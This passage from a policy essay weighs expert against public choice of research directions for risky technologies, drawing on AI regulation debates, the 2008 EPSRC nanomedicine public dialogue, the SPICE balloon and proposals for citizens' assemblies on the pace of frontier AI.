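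David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. His reason, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), is that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, while firms making many small custom models cannot. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those anyone can download and alter. Much depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's principles are about frontier models, and a high threshold for regulation would exempt most of the firms Sacks has in mind but would also miss some of the risks that worry the advocates.

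Critics on the left have a similar suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic. Karpf expects evaluators based at the company either to earn industry salaries, which would compromise them, or to earn much less and eventually apply for jobs there. He notes that banks also host outside supervisors, but only because the government requires it.

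Amodei partly answers this criticism in his November plan, which would make the evaluators compulsory, and he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. But Karpf is right to ask who pays them. A government that licenses evaluators still has to find people who understand frontier models and don't expect to work for the companies that make them.

### The case for expert choice

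Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the fullest account of what a good decision process would need if superintelligence were coming. They call for technical understanding, wisdom and the ability to reason from first principles. Expert advisers can supply some of the technical knowledge, but decision-makers still have to choose the right advisers and understand them. A decision-maker who can't follow a technical argument has no good way to respond when qualified experts disagree.

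They also ask for speed. If AI changes the world within months, a process as slow as negotiating a treaty may finish too late. But their wording also allows for slowing AI development until such processes can keep up, which would weaken one of the main arguments for leaving the choice to a few experts. Anyone who supports a waiting period to let safety researchers catch up could support extending it so that the public can be heard.

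The need for secrecy is another reason to keep some choices within a small group, because explaining in public why a line of research is dangerous may teach somebody how to do the damage. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that AI research may have to give up some of the openness normal in basic science and judge results partly by their likely uses. Unreleased Claude models recently found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but alarm among cryptographers led to an emergency review group. Few people outside cryptography could judge how much detail is safe to publish. But this kind of secrecy applies to methods, so people can still discuss whether society should pay for better encryption or more capable agents without seeing instructions for an attack.

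The last argument concerns people who don't exist yet. Extinction would deprive every later generation of a future, and no living public represents them. Bostrom and colleagues add digital minds, which might suffer unnoticed because they have no familiar way to show distress. A present-day majority could easily neglect both groups, but so could experts, whom future people haven't chosen either. The argument shows that somebody should speak for these interests, but it supports leaving the choice to scientists only if they are more likely than the public to do so.

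Bostrom and colleagues do not say that experts should decide. The "agency" they have in mind could be an individual or a collective, and they value a wide and diverse base of experience. They do question political participation, which people defend because it brings in more information, makes decisions reflect more interests, or is good in itself. A superintelligence might make the first two reasons obsolete by gathering the information and predicting everyone's preferences. That would be a reason to consult a superintelligence, but it gives little support to having a panel of human specialists choose research grants today, since they still have a great deal to learn from other people.

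### Whose risks and whose values

Nielsen extends his complaint about technocrats to advances that help attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom had called these advances neutral, but Nielsen argues that they still move power to the people who understand and control technology. In this respect, he finds supporters of differential technological development very similar to people who want almost no limits on technology.

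The forum essay on Enlightenment values offers a partial reply by defending the freedom of researchers, entrepreneurs and philanthropists to choose what to work on, since everyone must specialise in something and other people can correct their mistakes. It objects to a government imposing one choice on everybody, because the government may sort technologies badly, an industry may capture it, and an error may last for decades. This is a reasonable defence of having many funders, but it is weaker when a few of them supply most of a field's money, and it leaves out people who can neither fund nor do research.

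Cremer and Kemp (2021), who study existential risk themselves, argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field's most influential approach combines the fear of extinction with particular hopes for the future, including a far more technologically advanced humanity and enormous populations. Few people share all these hopes, yet they affect which dangers researchers study and which remedies they consider. Cremer and Kemp want a more diverse field and more democratic ways of deciding which risks humanity should take.

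One reply is that people can want to avoid extinction without sharing those hopes. Bostrom and his two colleagues try to make this reply precise with what they call a vector field. Suppose someone now gives a goal, such as economic equality, an emphasis of *X*. The analyst asks how that emphasis should change if superintelligence would create special circumstances *Y*, and writes the new value as *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). People can start with very different values of *X* and still agree on the direction of the change. The method avoids choosing one moral theory for everybody, but Bostrom and his colleagues decide which circumstances matter and which preferences are widely shared. Cremer and Kemp could fairly object that other people had no part in those decisions.

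In the 2023 *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson objected to treating safety as mainly an engineering problem. They argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a "safe" system should follow. Defenders of technical research can answer that the engineering is needed no matter who chooses the values, because a system that doesn't reliably follow instructions won't follow democratically chosen ones either. That is true, but it only justifies doing some alignment research. It doesn't settle how to divide a budget between alignment, protecting people from discrimination, and identifying systems that nobody should build.

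In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the community produces and spreads ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They found overlapping groups whose community-building and research reinforce each other, with many ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. People may meet the same assumptions in the advice that brings them into the field, the prizes they enter and the research they read. Consulting "lots of external people", as Coefficient Giving's trainees do, is a weak check on those assumptions if the people consulted entered the field in the same way.

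A close-knit group can still be right, and most young fields are small. The group also seems to be widening. The UK AI Security Institute offers Alignment Project grants to researchers from across disciplines, and one of the two Turing Award winners on its board, Shafi Goldwasser, is known for her work in cryptography. Researchers from other fields should help catch technical mistakes, but they are less likely to catch an assumption that professional researchers generally share, such as the belief that a problem needs more research.

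### What the scientists at Asilomar left out

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume after a voluntary moratorium. They agreed that experiments they judged riskier would need more secure laboratories or organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and that scientists would postpone the most dangerous ones. The meeting produced workable rules in a few days, and scientists often cite it as a model of responsible self-government.

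In *CRISPR Democracy*, by contrast, the STS scholars Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) argue that the organisers of the Asilomar conference made the problem manageable by reducing it to laboratory safety, a subject on which scientists were the natural authorities. The participants did not settle what people should use genetic engineering for, what its products would cost or who could get them, and those questions came back later. Genetically engineered insulin went on sale in 1982, and Americans have since fought over its price. The British dispute about GM crops was partly about who would own and benefit from them.

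There were good reasons to keep the agenda narrow. Safety was urgent, and a meeting that also had to agree on patents and medical prices might have agreed on nothing, while laboratories waited or went ahead without rules. Other institutions could take up the rest, but they took up much of it only after companies had invested and the technology had become hard to redirect.

Amodei's five principles have the same narrow focus on catastrophic risk and the speed of development. A regulator could enforce all of them and still have no say over whether the next large training run aims at curing diseases or replacing office workers.

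## How public deliberation picks research directions, and what it has changed

The clearest case of public deliberation influencing a research budget is the 2008 nanomedicine dialogue run for Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The council had decided to fund large projects applying nanotechnology to medicine and healthcare. It could not afford to fund all the many possible applications, so it had to concentrate on one or two.

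### Six topics and £15 million

EPSRC first consulted academics, clinicians and industry, and arrived at six possible topics. It then consulted the public, which funders normally don't do. *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* describes the workshops that the research firm BMRB held in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea that spring. In each city, 22 lay people chosen for demographic balance met twice, for a total of 88 people if everyone came back. They read material that an expert steering committee had approved, questioned scientists and social scientists, and discussed what was good and bad about each topic. EPSRC staff also attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious.

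*Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (Jones, 2008) reports a clear order of preference among the public. People put prevention and early diagnosis first, because early information would let them change how they lived. They put better-targeted drugs for serious diseases second, because these promised fewer side effects. Their biggest misgivings were about "theranostics", small devices in the body that would measure its chemistry and release treatment automatically.

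Scientists were excited about theranostics. Richard Jones, a physicist who advised EPSRC, told Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, that the participants thought it gave too much control to a gadget. They wanted technology that gave people more control over their own health. Timidity about risk doesn't fully explain their objection, because participants in the same workshops also rejected an overly cautious approach to nanotechnology in case the field stagnated.

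About a dozen experts on EPSRC's strategic advisory team made the final recommendation. They limited the £15 million call to early diagnosis and drug delivery, the public's two favourites.

Corbyn reported that the council had declined to fund some research largely because of public objections. Liam Blackwell, EPSRC's senior manager for nanotechnology, published a correction saying that the council had not ruled out any line of research and still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology within its remit. In *What the public think about nanomedicine*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones added that the dialogue had not changed the amount of money in the call. So the public influenced priorities within one call, but a scientist working on theranostics could still apply to EPSRC for a grant.

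It is hard to know how much even this was due to the workshops, because there is no comparable decision made without them. The advisory team also heard from researchers, doctors and companies, and might have picked the same two topics anyway. Jones said that the public had given EPSRC "something to think about which was not obvious". That is believable, because scientists and the public differed over theranostics, but Jones sat on the steering committee, so he was not a neutral judge.

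Jones acknowledged that the process had been expensive and time-consuming, and he did not expect EPSRC to repeat it for every funding decision. He thought listening to the public might lead to better decisions in applied fields like nanomedicine, but said this proposition "now needs testing". A proper test would require following the funded projects for years and comparing them with projects that experts alone had chosen.

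### The public's ranking beside Bostrom's list

The biotechnologies that Bostrom wanted to promote in 2002 allow a rough comparison with differential technological development. His list included antibacterial drugs and diagnostics, as well as vaccines and the other defences against disease. The matches below are a matter of judgement, since Bostrom was not writing about nanomedicine.

| Topic in the EPSRC dialogue | Response in the workshops | On Bostrom's list? | In the final call? |
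|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention and early diagnosis | First choice | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted drug delivery | Second choice | No | Yes |
| Control of pathogens, for example with antimicrobial surfaces | Lower priority | Roughly | No |
| Discovery of new drugs | Lower priority, partly because drug companies seemed to benefit | Partly | No |
| Materials for regenerative medicine | Lower priority | No | No |
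| Theranostics | Most misgivings | No | No |

Both procedures favour diagnostics, but for different reasons. Bostrom wanted to protect humanity from engineered diseases, while the participants wanted to learn of their own illnesses early enough to act. A new test for early cancer would give the participants what they wanted but would not help in a pandemic.

The two approaches differ more over pathogens. Someone worried about biological weapons would probably put pathogen control near the top, but the public participants ranked it below diagnosis and drug delivery. EPSRC had asked them about healthcare, which gave them little reason to think about weapons, so their ranking doesn't show that they would have rejected Bostrom's argument.

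Participants objected to theranostic implants, which adjust a patient's medicine, because patients would lose control over their own treatment. A procedure that ranks technologies only by catastrophic risk would not take this objection into account, even with more information about risk, because the implants don't threaten humanity's survival.

### The SPICE balloon

EPSRC soon faced a more contentious case as a co-funder of SPICE, a British geoengineering project. Its researchers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. The water was harmless, but the equipment's purpose troubled people because a full-scale version would spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight.

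Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten discuss the case in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), which names four dimensions of responsible innovation: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Responsiveness means being able to change course, and without it the other three produce reports but don't change the research.

EPSRC made the SPICE test conditional on an independent panel's review, which gave it a way to change course. In 2011 the panel was satisfied about safety and regulation, but asked for more work on how the team explained the project, where the research might lead, and what the public and other interested groups thought. EPSRC postponed the test.

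The scientists cancelled the SPICE test in 2012. Two people connected with the project had earlier applied for a patent on similar technology, which raised the question of who would profit from altering the climate, and there were still no agreed rules for such experiments. Environmental groups had also campaigned against the test. In separate workshops, most public participants were willing to let it go ahead as research, although few were comfortable with anyone using the technology. The panel's review delayed the test, but the patent dispute and the lack of rules were much of the reason it was cancelled, so SPICE should not be counted as research that deliberation stopped.

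### What the public has been asked about AI

Public exercises on AI have seldom covered what researchers should work on, the question EPSRC asked in its workshops. Most have dealt with how a finished model should behave or how an organisation should use it.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on statements such as "AI should be interesting" and to add their own. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, this model was less biased in some areas than the one trained on the company's own principles. The participants influenced how the model behaved, but they had no say over whether Anthropic should build a more capable one next.

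Also in 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public views. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, complains that it stayed far below the scale that OpenAI's reach would allow. Anthropic did not make its exercise a regular practice either. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for its model Claude, which a small internal team wrote with help from the model and a few outside experts.

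The 2026 assembly in Snohomish County, Washington State, was closer to a full citizens' assembly, a deliberative body of randomly selected people balanced to resemble the population. It considered how the county government should use AI. The organisers posted 15,000 letters and drew a balanced group from those who replied. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, written while the assembly was under way, gives 40 members, but Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, counted 29.

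The residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Those listed in Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* include human responsibility for decisions about people's rights or benefits, disclosure whenever the county uses AI, and pilot projects before wider use. One expert witness was struck by residents asking whether they would ever know that an algorithm had influenced a decision about them. These are sensible questions about an existing technology. News that local governments were already using AI prompted the assembly, so its deliberation on this subject was not upstream.

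In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* (*Science*, 2024), Stilgoe welcomes the companies' experiments but thinks they are narrow because the companies are interested in questions of design, not regulation. The companies want a set of shared human values to align their systems with, and politics seldom produces one. This explanation seems right about Collective Constitutional AI. A company that asks the public what its model should say has already decided to build the model, and the advice it gets may improve the model without threatening that decision.

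### Letting the public set the pace

Two recent proposals would give the public a say over development itself. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't say how to measure buy-in, and a poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly could easily give three different answers.

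In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and governments. They wrote in September, days after Amodei had called for a slower pace and other industry leaders had agreed. They argue that such agreement changes little by itself, because each company fears its rivals, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

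They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay in position. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. No hunter prefers the hare, so one would leave only for fear that another will.

An example with invented numbers shows how much trust this takes. Suppose that holding back to a slower, safer pace is worth 4 to a laboratory if all the others do the same, and nothing if any of them races. Racing is worth 3 whatever the others do. If *p* is the chance that all the others hold back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, so a laboratory should do it only if *p* is above 75 per cent. With four rivals that decide independently, being 90 per cent sure of each one is not enough, because the chance that all four hold back is only about 66 per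 cent (0.9⁴).

Landemore and Tang conclude that the competitors in the AI race need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification, so that everyone can check who is keeping to the pace, and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are engaged by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly drawn from the whole world might be more credible because it would belong to none of the competitors.

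This is a clever argument, but it depends on the game being a stag hunt. If racing while everyone else held back were worth 5, because a short lead brought lasting power, each laboratory would do best by racing no matter what the others did. A trustworthy witness would then only tell it that the others were holding back and it could take the lead. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. President Trump, as quoted by Hendrix (2026) in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, says that "whoever wins AI, wins". Whether he is wrong depends largely on how dangerous the technology is, which is a question for the researchers who study its risks.

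Randomly selected citizens also can't inspect a data centre themselves, so they would rely on technical inspectors, who would need access from the US and Chinese governments. An assembly couldn't secure that access, though it could make the inspectors' conclusions more credible.

### Menus, small groups and speed

Experts wrote the list of options in the EPSRC dialogue, so participants in Swansea could not rank other uses of the money, such as paying for nurses. Jones thinks the list made the exercise useful, because earlier dialogues on nanotechnology as a whole had ended in recommendations that some people found disappointingly generic. Organisers can let participants add their own options, as the Snohomish residents did, although someone else had still set the question there.

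Assemblies are also small enough to miss minorities by chance. In a random group of 29, a minority that makes up 2 per cent of the population has a 56 per cent chance of having no member (0.98 to the power of 29). Organisers can reserve places to prevent this, but they can't do much about who is willing to take part. Snohomish County got about one member for every 500 letters sent, and people who will give up three weekends to discuss AI policy may differ from those who won't.

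The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could help by combining the views of far more people than the tens or hundreds in a typical assembly. Landemore wants to start with a similar consultation, held worldwide through the chatbots that people already use, and follow it with slower deliberation between people. She admits that using chatbots poses a difficulty. An investigation of 25 leading models found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. The companies whose plans the public was judging would also own the tools that summarised the public's views.

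Public deliberation need not delay research funding much. A funder that takes months to choose between proposals can usually find time for two meetings. EPSRC held its workshops in the spring of 2008 and announced the call in June. Slowness matters more in an emergency, for which the forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a reasonable division of work. Citizens would decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in a crisis, and would judge afterwards whether the officials had kept to those limits. Specialists would diagnose the technical problem and respond to it.

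### Who is bound, and whether elections are enough

None of these exercises was binding. EPSRC's advisers were free to ignore the workshops, and the Snohomish council promised only to receive the recommendations and respond to them. Landemore accepts that no court would enforce a global AI constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily but which has gained weight over the decades because people can hold governments to it. The comparison is fair for norms that can mature slowly, but a norm that takes decades to work would come too late for a decision about whether to start a training run next month.

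A government could make an assembly's decision binding within its own borders, but it already has an elected legislature to make binding decisions. Jones reports that critics of public engagement commonly argue that the science minister answers to Parliament, not to a small group of people in a citizens' jury. But in the United States, the Trump administration rejected an AI slowdown, while Hendrix found five national polls in 2026 in which 55 to 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making the decisions in private without political accountability.

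The polls make it harder to argue that the government's position on AI is simply the public's. They don't prove that elections have failed, since people vote on many things besides AI. They also aren't enough for a funder to decide which research to slow down, because people can answer a poll without hearing any evidence or considering the downsides of a slowdown.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes the fullest case against new forms of participation. He argues that they duplicate institutions that already govern AI. He also argues that taking part requires time, money and connections, which the most disadvantaged people lack, so more participation may give more influence to those who already have plenty. He would rather improve existing institutions.

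Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that legislation always leaves important choices open. A law that requires watermarks on AI-generated text does not mean that voters have agreed to replace translators with machines. Similarly, a parliament may approve a total research budget without discussing what it is for. To make participation less of a burden, they suggest paying participants and involving people more in governing AI than in designing it, since design requires more unpaid expertise. Payment helps with lost wages, but less with the confidence and connections that Himmelreich also has in mind.

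Wielinga and Buijsman mainly argue that participation matters even when it doesn't improve the result. People who live under a decision should have a voice in it, and those in charge should take that voice seriously, because otherwise some people are subject to the power of others. They cite an experiment in which groups could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Participants considered the division fairer after this, although 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the participants may just have realised that the original division was hard to improve.

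If they are right, the EPSRC workshops were worthwhile even if the experts would have chosen the same two topics on their own. But they also accept that a fair procedure can sometimes matter more than the best outcome. That is easy to accept when the result is a slightly worse set of nanomedicine projects, but much harder when it might be a catastrophe that also harms people who had no part in the procedure.
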